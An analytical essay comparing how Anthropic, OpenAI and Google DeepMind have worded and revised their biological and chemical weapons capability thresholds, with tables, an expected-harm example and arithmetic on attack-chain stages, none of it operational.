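CB-1 keeps most of the sentence from the main table of version 2.0. To meet the threshold, a model must still "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain a weapon and deploy it. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons and added that the chemical or biological weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It also removed the longer definition in the appendix, including the 2023 baseline and the one-year limit. The table compares the novice threshold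 across all versions.

| Part | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is helped | No type of user; non-state attackers expected first | People with basic technical backgrounds | People with basic technical backgrounds |
| How much help | Enough to raise the risk of catastrophe "substantially" | "Significantly" helps | "Significantly" helps |
| Which stages | None named | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, with "or" throughout in the appendix | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it |
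| Which weapon | CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | CBRN weapons | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons |
| Baseline | Resources such as search engines and textbooks, without other companies' language models | Online resources of 2023 | None in the definition |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None in the definition | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |

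The new minimum level of harm makes the threshold harder to meet. Taken literally, CBRN-3 could cover a model that helped graduates poison a few dozen people with a chemical agent. That model would not meet CB-1, because the weapon has no serious potential for catastrophe. The word "potential" makes this requirement somewhat less strict, since the weapon only has to be capable of catastrophic damage, even if the novice's own attack doesn't cause it.

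How far the threshold rises depends on what "catastrophic" means, and Anthropic's use of the word has changed. In 2023, Anthropic used it for harms starting at thousands of deaths. In version 3.1, it instead explained "catastrophic risk" as the risk of the most severe harms from advanced AI, and gave "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. If that explanation also applies to "catastrophic damages" in CB-1, many agents that could kill thousands of people would fall below the threshold. Anthropic probably did not mean this, because it has a separate threshold for weapons on the scale of a pandemic. But the text does not rule it out, and Anthropic could have settled the question by giving a number.

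The missing baseline could matter just as much, because testers could now count current AI models among the existing resources, which would raise the threshold every year. Anthropic's later revision of CB-2 suggests that the company still uses 2023 as its baseline, but the definition of CB-1 doesn't require testers to do so.

As in OpenAI's 2025 text, removing radiological and nuclear weapons narrows the threshold for novices more than restricting it to existing threats does. Anthropic had allowed for such a change in version 1.0, where it said in a footnote that some CBRN fields would become more or less relevant to its testing over time.

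Anthropic describes version 3.0 in the change log only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate post for the reasons. In the policy, the company argues that AI is developing too quickly to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a short news summary, the company found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. These are reasons for flexible testing, but they don't explain why CB-1 should be defined in less detail than CBRN-3, since a stated baseline and a time limit make a threshold less ambiguous.

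### The first version of CB-2

Anthropic first defined CB-2 broadly, as a model's ability to "significantly help threat actors" create or obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could cause damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". It gave moderately resourced teams with expert backing as an example of such actors.

This wording covered more kinds of attacker than CBRN-4, because the team no longer had to belong to a state programme. It also changed "substantially uplift" to "significantly help", which probably makes little difference, and dropped the explanation about junior biologists reaching a world-class level, which may have made the threshold easier to reach.

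The minimum level of harm had a larger effect in the other direction, narrowing the threshold. CBRN-4 had no minimum, so a weapon far less destructive than a pandemic could count. CB-2 required an agent to be more harmful than COVID-19, which killed millions of people, but Anthropic did not say how much more harmful.

Neither CB-1 nor CB-2 covers a model that helps a team of experts produce a known biological weapon much faster but is of no use to a recent graduate. CBRN-4 did cover this case, because greatly speeding up existing processes was one of its examples. CB-1 excludes it because the people who benefit are not novices, and CB-2 excludes it because its heading limits it to novel weapons. OpenAI created almost the same gap in April 2025 when it removed its Medium level.

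The gap matters most for a programme that has money and trained staff but has failed for years at one technical step. A model below both thresholds could still solve that step and make the programme succeed.

### Replacing a world-leading specialist

Three months later, in version 3.3, Anthropic redefined CB-2. A model now meets CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, of July 2026, keeps this definition.

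Anthropic then explains what this means in practice. With the model, a well-resourced team could carry out the whole task, from designing an agent to spreading it. Without the model, the team would have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Four footnotes make the terms more concrete:

- The weapon must be able to cause consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".
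- A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes.
- "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- A "small number" of specialists means, for example, hundreds.

Anthropic's later wording requires a model to provide more help. A model can significantly help a team by saving it months of work, but it substitutes for a specialist only if the team no longer needs one. The specialist must also be rare, so a model that supplied knowledge held by thousands of people would not meet the definition. The later wording also requires the whole task, including the design of the agent, whereas the earlier wording would have accepted a team that obtained and deployed a weapon.

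Between April and June 2026, the scale of harm required for CB-2 fell from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage of about the same size. CB-2 therefore came to include a new agent that could cause another pandemic like COVID-19, provided that the model gave enough help.

The effect of the change in attackers is less clear. A well-resourced team can do more with the same model than a moderately resourced one, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But recent PhDs may know less than the experts in the earlier example, in which case the model has to supply more of the knowledge. Anthropic says it is focusing on realistic teams of attackers, which leaves testers some room to adjust the team's money and skill.

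The earlier CB-2 had no baseline, and this one is the first in any of Anthropic's thresholds to include AI models explicitly. Help that the best models of 2023 could already give no longer counts towards the threshold. This probably raises the bar only slightly compared with a baseline without AI, since Anthropic had placed the leading models of 2023 at ASL-2. Fixing the year matters more, because it keeps later models out of the baseline.

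The new wording also contains the assumption that scarce expertise is the main obstacle to making a novel weapon. If laboratory skill or access to materials were a greater obstacle, a team could have a model with all of a leading specialist's knowledge and still fail. The model would then fall short of CB-2, because the team could not complete the whole task. Testers who looked only at the model's knowledge would conclude that it had reached CB-2.

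The May definition partly returns to the CBRN-4 gloss of 2025, which also concerned whether a model could bring junior scientists to a world-class level. The newer target may be easier to reach, since a world-class state programme presumably employs several leading specialists and CB-2 requires the model to replace only one. But CB-2 also requires a pandemic-scale weapon and includes the work of deploying it, neither of which was part of CBRN-4.

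### Was the change to CB-2 only a clarification?

Anthropic's only stated reason for the new definition was that it would "better track the threat model of concern". Six weeks later, it used the same phrase for a revision of its threshold on automated AI research. In the change log of version 3.4, Anthropic also described the case that had caused difficulty for the AI research threshold and explained how it had resolved that case, but it gave no such explanation for the biology definition.

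ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to companies' documents, reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 described the new CB-2 threshold as a clarification and not a substantive revision. One way to check this is to ask whether the same model could be classified differently under the old and new wording.

The table shows whether each of four hypothetical models would meet the three definitions if it were available to a state-funded team of recent PhD biologists with millions of dollars. The CBRN-4 results are based on the main sentence of that definition, not on its narrower explanation.

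| What the model does for the team | CBRN-4, March 2025 | CB-2, February 2026 | CB-2, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatly speeds up work on a known biological weapon | Yes | No | No |
| Helps significantly with a new agent about as harmful as COVID-19, but the team still needs a leading specialist | Yes | No | No |
| Replaces the specialist for a new agent about as harmful as COVID-19 | Yes | No | Yes |
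| Helps significantly with a new agent far more harmful than COVID-19, but the team still needs a leading specialist | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the four models are classified differently under the February and May wordings. Unlike February's, the May wording includes the model that replaces a specialist for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19, but excludes the model that gives significant but incomplete help with something much worse. Based on the published wording alone, the revision was substantive and can't be described simply as stricter or looser.

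Some evidence does support Anthropic's description. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the February wording of CB-2, then explains that a model would need to perform at the level of a world-leading expert or a top research team. If Anthropic was already applying the threshold this way, the model in the last row would not have met CB-2 in February either. The May text would then have written down a standard that Anthropic's testers were already using for the amount of help a model gives.

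This defence doesn't cover the scale of harm. The May wording lowered the threshold from weapons "far beyond" COVID-19 to weapons "comparable to" COVID-19, whatever level of expertise the testers had in mind.

Anthropic's policy page has redlines, which are copies with the edits marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4, making changes in those versions easier to check. It lists none for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, which introduced the novice threshold, CBRN-4, and CB-1 and CB-2.

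## Comparing Google DeepMind's wording from 2024 onwards

Google DeepMind began in May 2024 with two biological thresholds, one for helping amateurs and one for helping experts. In February 2025 it replaced both with a single threshold based on an attacker's resources, and that September it rewrote the threshold in terms of expected harm. In April 2026 it kept that wording and added a lower tier.

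The table summarizes each definition, with the company's own words in quotation marks.

| Version | Level | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | "Significantly" enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats that could make that person better able to cause severe harm, "compared to other means" |
| May 2024 | Bio expert enablement level 1 | "Significantly" enables an expert, meaning someone with at least a PhD, to develop novel biological threats that could lead to "an incident of high severity" |
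| February 2025 | CBRN uplift 1 | Can "significantly assist" a low-resourced actor with "dual-use scientific protocols", giving a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" |
| September 2025 | CBRN uplift level 1 | Gives actors with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| April 2026 | CBRN uplift level 1 | No change |
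| April 2026 | CBRN uplift tracked capability level | Gives the same actors uplift that creates a "material risk" of CBRN attacks with "significant but not severe harm" |

### Amateurs and experts in 2024

Google DeepMind gave a separate reason for each of its 2024 levels. It thought many harmful agents were out of reach for amateurs, who did not know which ones were dangerous or how to acquire and misuse them. A language model that supplied this knowledge could make society much more vulnerable to fatal attacks. For experts, the company worried about the very small number of agents that can do exceptional harm. An expert who enhanced one of these agents, or found another just as harmful, would make a very severe attack or accident more likely.

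Because Google DeepMind mentioned accidents, the expert level could arguably cover a well-meaning scientist whose creation escaped from a laboratory. Since 2025, the CBRN thresholds have been in a part of the framework that covers only deliberate misuse.

The baseline for amateurs was ambiguous. "Other means" could refer to other sources of help, such as the internet, or to other ways of causing harm, such as explosives. If a model helped someone make a biological agent that was less deadly than a bomb they could already build, the model might meet the threshold under the first reading but not the second. The expert level had no baseline.

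### One level in place of two

CBRN uplift 1 changed all six parts of the threshold. It extended the threshold from biological weapons to all CBRN weapons and removed the distinction between known and novel threats.

Replacing "enable" with "assist" lowered the threshold, because a model can assist people who would have succeeded anyway. But Google DeepMind also raised it by requiring the assistance to substantially increase the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. A model could be very useful for laboratory work and still not meet the threshold if laboratory work was never the attacker's main obstacle.

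Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold applied to help with developing a threat. In February 2025 this became help with dual-use protocols, procedures that serve both legitimate research and weapons work. However, the outcome specified was now a mass casualty event, which an attacker can cause only by releasing a weapon as well as making it.

"Mass casualty event" is more specific than "severe harm" because it excludes purely economic damage, but Google DeepMind did not say how many deaths or injuries would qualify. Its only example of such an event was an attack with a self-replicating agent.

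The baseline is the part of the wording that improved most. In a footnote, Google DeepMind specified a comparison with "not using generative AI systems", which removed the ambiguity about bombs and kept earlier chatbots out of the baseline. Unlike OpenAI's 2021 baseline, this one has no date, so it can still rise slowly as ordinary websites and textbooks improve. For one of its cyberattack thresholds, Google DeepMind measured uplift against 2024 AI technology. Like OpenAI, it chose a more cautious baseline for biology than for another risk in the same document.

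### Skill, means and the missing expert

Changing "non-expert" to "low-resourced" makes the threshold depend on attackers' resources instead of their knowledge. The table shows how this affects four kinds of attacker, assuming "resources" means money, equipment and staff.

| Who gets the help | May 2024 | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student working alone on a small budget | Covered for known threats | Covered | Covered |
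| A PhD biologist working alone on a small budget | Covered for novel threats | Covered | Covered |
| A rich group with no scientists | Covered for known threats | Not covered | Covered only if its resources count as medium |
| A state programme with its own experts | Covered for novel threats | Not covered | Not covered |

Google DeepMind has not defined "resources" in any version. If testers count expertise as a resource, the biologist may no longer be low-resourced, and the rich group may no longer be well-resourced. Two teams could therefore disagree about both middle rows even if they agree on what the model can do.

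Google DeepMind removed the expert level, but its new wording still covers experts with few resources. In 2024, neither level covered a model that helped a trained biologist make a known agent. Since February 2025, such help can count if the biologist has few resources. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current thresholds still have a gap similar to the one in Google DeepMind's 2024 wording.

Google DeepMind later dropped well-funded experts from its threshold. A model that helped a state laboratory design a new pathogen would have met the 2024 expert level, but it would not meet any later version unless it also helped people with fewer resources. Less than two months after the change, Anthropic did the opposite and added its threshold for state programmes.

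Google DeepMind does not seem to have explained this change. In a footnote to version 2.0, the company explains why it removed a different category, on models that act autonomously, but it includes no such note about the expert level. The announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), lists three main changes, concerning security, the procedure for safeguards and AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. It does not mention the new biological wording.

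Google DeepMind came closest to giving a reason in September 2025, when it wrote that actors with low to medium resources would probably "experience the most CBRN uplift". That is plausible, since a state programme can hire the specialists that a small group lacks. But a little uplift to a programme that can already produce weapons could do more damage than a lot of uplift to a group that will probably fail anyway. The company made this kind of argument in 2024 about agents of exceptional harm, and did not answer it in the later versions.

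The switch from skill to resources also makes testing harder. Testers can recruit people without biology training and measure what they achieve with a model, but to test for limited resources, they have to decide what budget, equipment and staff the imagined attacker has. A model can't supply money or equipment, so it can only help such an attacker make better use of what they already have.

### What an expected-harm test adds

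The September 2025 wording no longer requires the help to be "significant" or the increase in ability to be "substantial". What counts is how much harm the uplift can be expected to add. Expected harm is the average harm over all the ways events could turn out, weighted by how likely each one is. In a simple case:

> Expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

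In an invented scenario, ten groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 5,000 people. Without generative AI, each group has a one in 10,000 chance of success, so the expected harm is five deaths a year. A model that raises the chance to three in 10,000 adds ten expected deaths, for a total of 15. If the model also encourages ten more groups to try, the total rises to 30, of which the model has added 25.

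A capability test would measure only how much a model changes an attack's chance of success. An expected-harm test also needs estimates of how many people would try and how many would die. These depend on things outside the model, such as vaccines, policing and the number of people who want to carry out an attack. Better vaccines could therefore take an unchanged model below the threshold.

Anthropic's first policy had the same difficulty, and in October 2024 Anthropic changed the basis of its threshold from expected harm to an attacker's abilities. Google DeepMind made the opposite change eleven months later. Its new wording fits awkwardly with its general definition of a critical capability level (CCL) as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm, because expected harm is not a capability of a model.

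The reference scenarios could solve much of this problem by fixing the attackers, the weapon and the surrounding conditions in advance, so that testers need only estimate what the model changes. Google DeepMind wrote that it had developed specific scenarios for each area of risk, but it did not describe them in the framework. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes a search for scenarios in which the model could "plausibly" give threat actors meaningful uplift leading to severe harm. The threshold now depends mostly on these scenarios, which Google DeepMind can change without editing the published sentence, just as Anthropic can change its confidential list of capabilities.

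An expected-harm test has an advantage over OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording for novices, which leaves open how many of them must succeed. It adds up the harm across all attackers, so even a very low success rate can matter if enough people try or if each success is deadly enough.

The phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is ambiguous. It could mean that the added harm must be severe even after testers allow for the low chance of success, or that the model raises the chance of an attack that would be severe if it succeeded.

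The two readings set very different thresholds in the invented scenario. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe", so this example assumes at least 1,000 deaths. If the model must add 1,000 expected deaths a year, it would have to raise each of the ten groups' chance of success from 0.01% to about 2%, a roughly 200-fold increase. If only the attack has to be severe, a model that triples each group's chance adds to the expected harm from severe attacks and could meet the threshold. The wording sets no minimum for the added harm in that case.

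Google DeepMind probably means that the attack must be severe. In the 2026 tracked level, "significant but not severe" describes the harm an attack could cause, without adjusting for its probability. This looser meaning also suits a precautionary threshold better than one based on expected deaths, because even a dangerous model would add few expected deaths if attempts were rare.

### The reasons for the 2025 rewrite

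In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its CCL definitions to identify the critical threats that need the most rigorous governance and safeguards. They added that the company would continue to apply some safeguards before a model reached a CCL. This suggests that Google DeepMind wanted to reserve the threshold for the worst dangers.

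Google DeepMind's published definition became less precise. The company replaced the mention of scientific protocols, the mass casualty event and the example of a self-replicating agent with undefined terms. Its internal scenarios may be much more precise, but outsiders can't check them.

It is also unclear whether the rewrite raised or lowered the threshold. Including attackers with medium resources lowers it, since they can do more with the same help. Removing "significantly" and "substantial" also lowers it if any additional expected harm counts. But if the added harm itself must be severe, the threshold rises by far more than these changes lower it. The stated aim of focusing on critical threats suggests a higher threshold, although the wording alone does not establish one.

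### What an alert means

A model that reaches an alert threshold in Google DeepMind's early warning tests has not necessarily reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL). In 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines model size, training data and better algorithms. It also aimed to test them after every three months of fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model. The tests had to be easy enough for a model to pass them at least one such interval before it reached a CCL.

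In version 2.0 the company replaced the fixed intervals with a plan to test its most powerful models "regularly", but it kept the idea of a safety buffer. The process since then has had four steps:

1. The company runs early warning tests on the model, with tools and other additions that users are likely to give it.
2. If the results reach the alert threshold, staff assess how close the model is to the CCL, with help from outside experts where needed.
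3. The company draws up a response plan, which may require more testing if the model is still far from the CCL.
4. The company decides whether the model has reached or will reach the CCL, and which further safeguards it needs.

In the 2024 version, Google DeepMind planned to apply safeguards to models that reached the alert stage. Since February 2025 it has required a safety case only for models that reach a CCL, so after an alert the company first assesses whether the model has reached one. The CBRN alert reported in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) was therefore a warning, not a finding that the model had reached the CCL.

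In April 2026, Google DeepMind began allowing alerts to draw on expert assessments as well as test results. The company may now also update the alert threshold, presumably by raising it, if a model sets off an alert but remains far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable. This makes sense if the original test was too easy, because an alert that every new model sets off is of little use. But readers can't compare alerts for two models without knowing whether the threshold changed between them.

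The company's statement about Gemini 4 Argon, its frontier model of October 2026, does not fit neatly into these steps. In a summary that Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company wrote that it could not rule out the model "approaching" the CBRN threshold for "biological information risks" before safeguards. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model reached the threshold, or even that the company could not rule out that it had. The statement also covers only help with biological information, whereas the published threshold covers all CBRN weapons and does not distinguish information from other help. Mowshowitz called the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

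### The lower tier of 2026

The tracked capability level (TCL) for CBRN is a separate threshold for less harmful attacks. A model could help someone carry out a small chemical attack and reach the TCL while remaining far from the CCL. Google DeepMind uses early warning tests for both levels but sets alert thresholds only for CCLs, so reaching the TCL is not the same as setting off an alert. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains a separate CBRN assessment for each level.

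The company said it added the tier to help it "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". Seven months earlier, it had focused its CCL definitions on the most critical threats. It may have wanted to track some of the dangers the 2025 wording left out, although it did not say so.

In the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI, writing in a personal capacity, welcomed the new tier because it lets the company manage risks before they become severe. But they also pointed out that Google DeepMind does not explain where "significant" harm ends and "severe" harm begins. An attack that killed 200 people could belong to either tier. The lack of a clear boundary is a serious omission because a model needs a safety case at the CCL but not at the TCL.

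According to the commentary, the two CBRN levels differ only in the severity of the harm, but their wording also differs on probability. The TCL requires a "material risk" of an attack, which suggests that a very small increase in probability is not enough. The CCL requires additional expected harm, with no such minimum. Google DeepMind may not have intended this difference, but a tester who read the definitions literally could demand stronger evidence of a likely attack for the lower tier than for the higher one.

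The GovAI author also wanted better reasons for the choice of levels and more external accountability. Google DeepMind says it will involve outside experts "as needed", but does not specify when, in what role or with what information. Outside review matters more for its CBRN threshold than for a more detailed one, because the company judges both the scenarios and the boundary between the two tiers internally.

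### How the three companies' thresholds moved

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still define their biological thresholds differently. All three now exclude recent AI models from at least one biological baseline, but they do not define the attacker in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic have narrowed the range of weapons covered, while Google DeepMind has widened it. The table traces the main biological weapons thresholds from each company's first framework to its current one.

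| Part | OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | Anthropic, 2023 to 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is helped | Experts removed from Medium and High but kept at Critical; untrained people moved from Critical to High | From no specified user to novices; state programmes added, then replaced by well-resourced teams | From non-experts and experts to low-resourced actors, then low to medium resourced actors |
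| How much help | From "meaningfully improved" to "meaningful counterfactual" assistance | From a substantial rise in risk to significant help for novices; for teams, replacing a scarce specialist | From significant help to uplift that adds expected harm |
| Which stages | Creation in both versions | From none named to making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | From development to scientific protocols, then unpublished scenarios |
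| Which weapon | From CBRN to biological and chemical; known threats only for novices | From CBRN to chemical and biological, with separate thresholds for novel and non-novel weapons | From known and novel biological threats to all CBRN |
| Baseline | From existing resources to the tools of 2021 | From search engines and textbooks to the online resources of 2023; now none for novices and the AI models of 2023 for teams | From "other means" to a world without generative AI |
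| Scale of harm | From "many individuals" to thousands of people | From thousands of deaths to no minimum, then catastrophic potential for novices and COVID-19 scale for teams | From severe harm to mass casualties, then "severe scale", with a lower tier added |

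## Deciding whether a threshold means the whole attack chain or one step

An attacker has to get through every stage of the attack chain, but a model may help with only one. Whether that help counts towards a threshold depends on words such as "and", "or" and "create", which the companies have not used consistently. The choice between the whole chain and one step matters most when some stages are much harder than others, because help with one stage can then leave the chance of a successful attack almost unchanged or make it ten times as high.

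### "And" and "or" in the published wording

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained two versions of its novice threshold. The summary table covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" CBRN weapons. The appendix covered significant assistance in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. A model that could significantly help such people plan the release of a weapon, but was no use for making or acquiring one, would meet the definition in the appendix but apparently not the one in the table.

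Either version could arguably take priority. Anthropic presented the table as a summary of thresholds set out in full in the appendix, which favours the appendix's "or". But it justified the threshold by the number of people who could cause "this sort of damage", which favours "and", because a weapon does its damage only when someone releases it. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic left unintended ambiguities to the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and said it would aim to clarify them in the next update. In that update, version 3.0, Anthropic kept the "and" and dropped the appendix. It still uses "create/obtain and deploy" in version 3.4.

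Even the "and" has two possible meanings. It could require the model to help with every stage, or to help people complete the whole attack, whichever stage the help concerns. Under the second meaning, help with one stage would be enough if people could not complete the attack without it. Anthropic's old appendix supports the second meaning, because testers were to compare what attackers "could achieve" with and without the model.

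OpenAI's wording has a different gap, because its High threshold concerns help that enables novices to "create" known threats, while the introduction to the same document refers to barriers to "creating and using" weapons. OpenAI's tests cover five stages: the first idea, acquisition, production, preparation and release. If OpenAI gives weight to the release stage, a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon might be judged to fall short of High because it is poor at helping with release, which the definition leaves out. Strong results on release could also push a model towards High even if it adds little to anyone's ability to make a weapon.

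A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or by using connected equipment to complete the "full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" of a biological threat without human help. "Full" suggests a whole chain, but "and/or" means that engineering alone or synthesis alone could qualify, and neither term covers release.

Anthropic's May 2026 definition of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, is the clearest of the three on this point. It requires that a well-resourced team be able to accomplish "end-to-end agent design and deployment" with the model. Anthropic lists design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination as parts of that work, but adds "as relevant", so a team may skip a part that its weapon does not need. The list does not mention acquisition, so testers presumably have to either include it in the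 end-to-end task or assume that the team can manage it.

### The case for counting one stage

The best argument for counting help with a single stage is that one hard stage may be all that stops most attackers. A group might have money, a laboratory and a plan but fail repeatedly at one technical problem. A model that solved only that problem would let the group finish the attack, but a threshold that required help with every stage would not cover it.

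Attackers also differ in what they lack. One may be unable to acquire materials, another may have poor laboratory skills, and a third may not know how to plan a release. A model that helps with only one of these stages may be enough for one attacker, even though it doesn't help the other two. The risk from a model with millions of users therefore depends on whether any of them lacks only the part it supplies.

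An attacker can also use one model for planning, another for troubleshooting, and people or published sources for the rest. If every developer tested only whether its own model could support a complete attack, every model could pass even if several of them together could support such an attack.

Testers cannot safely observe a complete attack, so a developer that waits for evidence about the whole chain may not get it until a real attack occurs.

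### The case for counting the whole chain

The opposing argument starts from the fact that an unfinished attack kills nobody. If a novice can already complete a stage, better help with it changes little. A model might cut two days of reading to ten minutes, but the novice would still fail at the same later stage. If the "or" is read literally, a model could cross the threshold by giving excellent help with only the easiest stage.

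Much of the knowledge involved in an attack also has legitimate uses in medicine and research, so safeguards that trigger too early restrict students and scientists without preventing attacks. Anthropic gave a similar reason for matching its safeguards to the level of risk, writing that it wanted protection "without unnecessarily hindering progress". Also, if nearly every new model met a threshold, developers could no longer use it to identify the more dangerous ones.

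Gaining practical skill and getting materials may be the hardest obstacles for a novice, and they are the ones a text-based model can do least about directly. It can explain a procedure, but it cannot carry it out or make a supplier sell to someone. If so, a model could give expert answers about most stages and the chance of a successful attack might still be close to zero.

This is a strong argument against counting help with any stage, however easy, but it doesn't show that a model must help with every stage to cross the threshold. Even if only completed attacks matter, a model that removes the only obstacle to completing one should count. The most defensible test is therefore how much the model raises the chance of completing the attack. Google DeepMind's expected-harm wording of September 2025 already works this way, since help with a stage counts only for the harm it can be expected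 to add.

### Arithmetic with five stages

A simple invented example shows how far apart the readings can be. Suppose an attack has five stages, an attacker gets one try at each, and success at one stage tells us nothing about success at another. The chance of completing the attack is then the five separate chances multiplied together:

> Chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each of the five stages has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 3.1% chance. The table compares this case with one in which four stages have a 50% chance and one has a 5% chance.

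| Starting point | What the model changes | Overall chance before | Overall chance after | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five stages at 50% | Raises one stage to 90% | 3.1% | 5.6% | 1.8 |
| All five stages at 50% | Raises all five to 90% | 3.1% | 59% | 19 |
| Four at 50%, one at 5% | Raises one of the easier stages to 90% | 0.31% | 0.56% | 1.8 |
| Four at 50%, one at 5% | Raises all four easier stages to 90% | 0.31% | 3.3% | 10.5 |
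| Four at 50%, one at 5% | Raises only the hard stage to 50% | 0.31% | 3.1% | 10 |

Raising the chance of success at one stage multiplies the overall chance by the same factor, whatever the chances at the other stages. Perfect help with a stage where a novice already succeeds 90% of the time can therefore multiply the overall chance by at most 1.11, while perfect help with a stage where the novice succeeds 5% of the time could multiply it by 20.

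When all five stages are equally hard, it doesn't matter which one a model helps with, so a rule such as "one stage doesn't count, but three do" would work tolerably well. No rule that only counts stages works when they are uneven. Helping with the hard stage alone is worth about as much as helping with the other four, so a threshold that required help with every stage would miss a tenfold increase. A threshold that counted help with any stage would treat a model that helped with the hard stage the same as one that made an easy stage slightly easier.

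The hard stage also limits how much help with the other stages can achieve. Even if a model guaranteed success at the other four, the attacker in the lower rows would still fail 95% of the time. This calculation illustrates the whole-chain argument, which holds as long as the hard stage remains difficult.

Both "and" and "or" might miss small improvements that add up. A model that raises the chance of success at every stage from 50% to 60% doesn't help dramatically with any of them. A tester might reasonably decide that none of the improvements is significant, even though together they multiply the overall chance of success by about 2.5.

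Some of Anthropic's test results follow the same multiplication. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model scored 0.88 on the design part of a virology task, 0.87 on the laboratory protocol part, and 0.77 end to end, which is the product of the two part scores. Anthropic treats an end-to-end score above 0.80 as notable, so Opus 4.8 fell short even though it exceeded 0.80 on both parts. Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.90 on each part and 0.81 end to end, just above 0.80. By the same multiplication, a model that scored 0.88 on each part of a five-part task would score only 0.53 end to end.

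### When the stages are not independent

The example assumes that success at one stage is unrelated to success at the others, which is rarely true of people. Someone who is careful and skilled at one kind of laboratory work is probably better than average at other kinds.

Suppose half of all attackers are capable and succeed at each of five stages 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average at each stage is still 50%, but about 30% of attackers complete all five, nearly all of them from the capable half. If the stages were independent, 3.1% would. A model that raises the success rate at one stage to 90% for everyone barely increases the share who complete all five, because the capable half were already at 90% and the other half still have a 10% chance at each of the other four. A tester who saw the average for that stage rise from 50% to 90% and assumed independence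 would expect 1.8 times as many successful attacks.

Repeated attempts also weaken the assumption. An attacker with a 5% chance at the hard stage who can try 14 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The difficulty of the stage then depends on time and money, and a model can help by making each attempt faster or explaining why the last one failed. The calculation fails if the attacker keeps making the same mistake or can't tell that an attempt has failed. Until 2026, Anthropic's novice threshold assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year, which allows many attempts at some stages and perhaps only one at others.

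Some attackers can skip a hard stage. The wording "create/obtain" covers this possibility, since someone who obtains a finished weapon does not have to make one. Decisions at the planning stage can also make later stages easier or harder. Good planning advice could therefore help an attacker more than the planning stage's own success rate suggests, even if planning looks easy when testers study it alone. Advice that is confident but wrong may ruin later work, even if the attacker carries out that work perfectly.

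These complications favour different readings. Differences in skill can make help with one stage less valuable than the simple multiplication suggests, while better planning can make it more valuable. Testers therefore need to explain how the stages affect one another as well as score each one. Anthropic's 2024 policy came close to requiring this. For each threshold, the company had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential combinations of attackers, attack pathways, "model capability bottlenecks" and harms.

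### What limits real attackers

The arithmetic cannot show which stage is hardest, and the evidence on that is thin. In a February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it expected making a biological weapon to take months, and that a non-expert would probably need "substantial and persistent guidance", with dozens of questions over weeks or longer. Anthropic had consulted Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and drew on an expert workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum.

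Anthropic chose its safeguards based on this view of the chain. It worried most about universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact, because an attacker could rely on them for a whole project. A jailbreak that works only briefly or makes the model's answers worse should be much less useful. But Anthropic conceded that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It thought its safeguards would still reduce the risk in that case, though it was less sure by how much.

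Anthropic also wrote that access to materials does more to limit radiological and nuclear threats, whereas knowledge can speed up chemical and biological work much more. This suggests that a model could remove more of the barrier in biology, though it wouldn't make acquisition easy. In the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic listed acquisition bottlenecks, operational constraints and tacit laboratory knowledge among the factors that make real-world risk hard to quantify.

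The main dispute is about tacit knowledge, which Anthropic describes as the ability to translate theory into practice. It reports that experts disagree about how important this is. If most tacit knowledge can be learned only by doing the work, a novice with perfect written instructions will still fail at the practical stages, and written tests will overstate how dangerous a model is. If much of it can be put into words, or if a model can help a novice diagnose each failure, the barrier is lower and written tests are a better guide to the risk.

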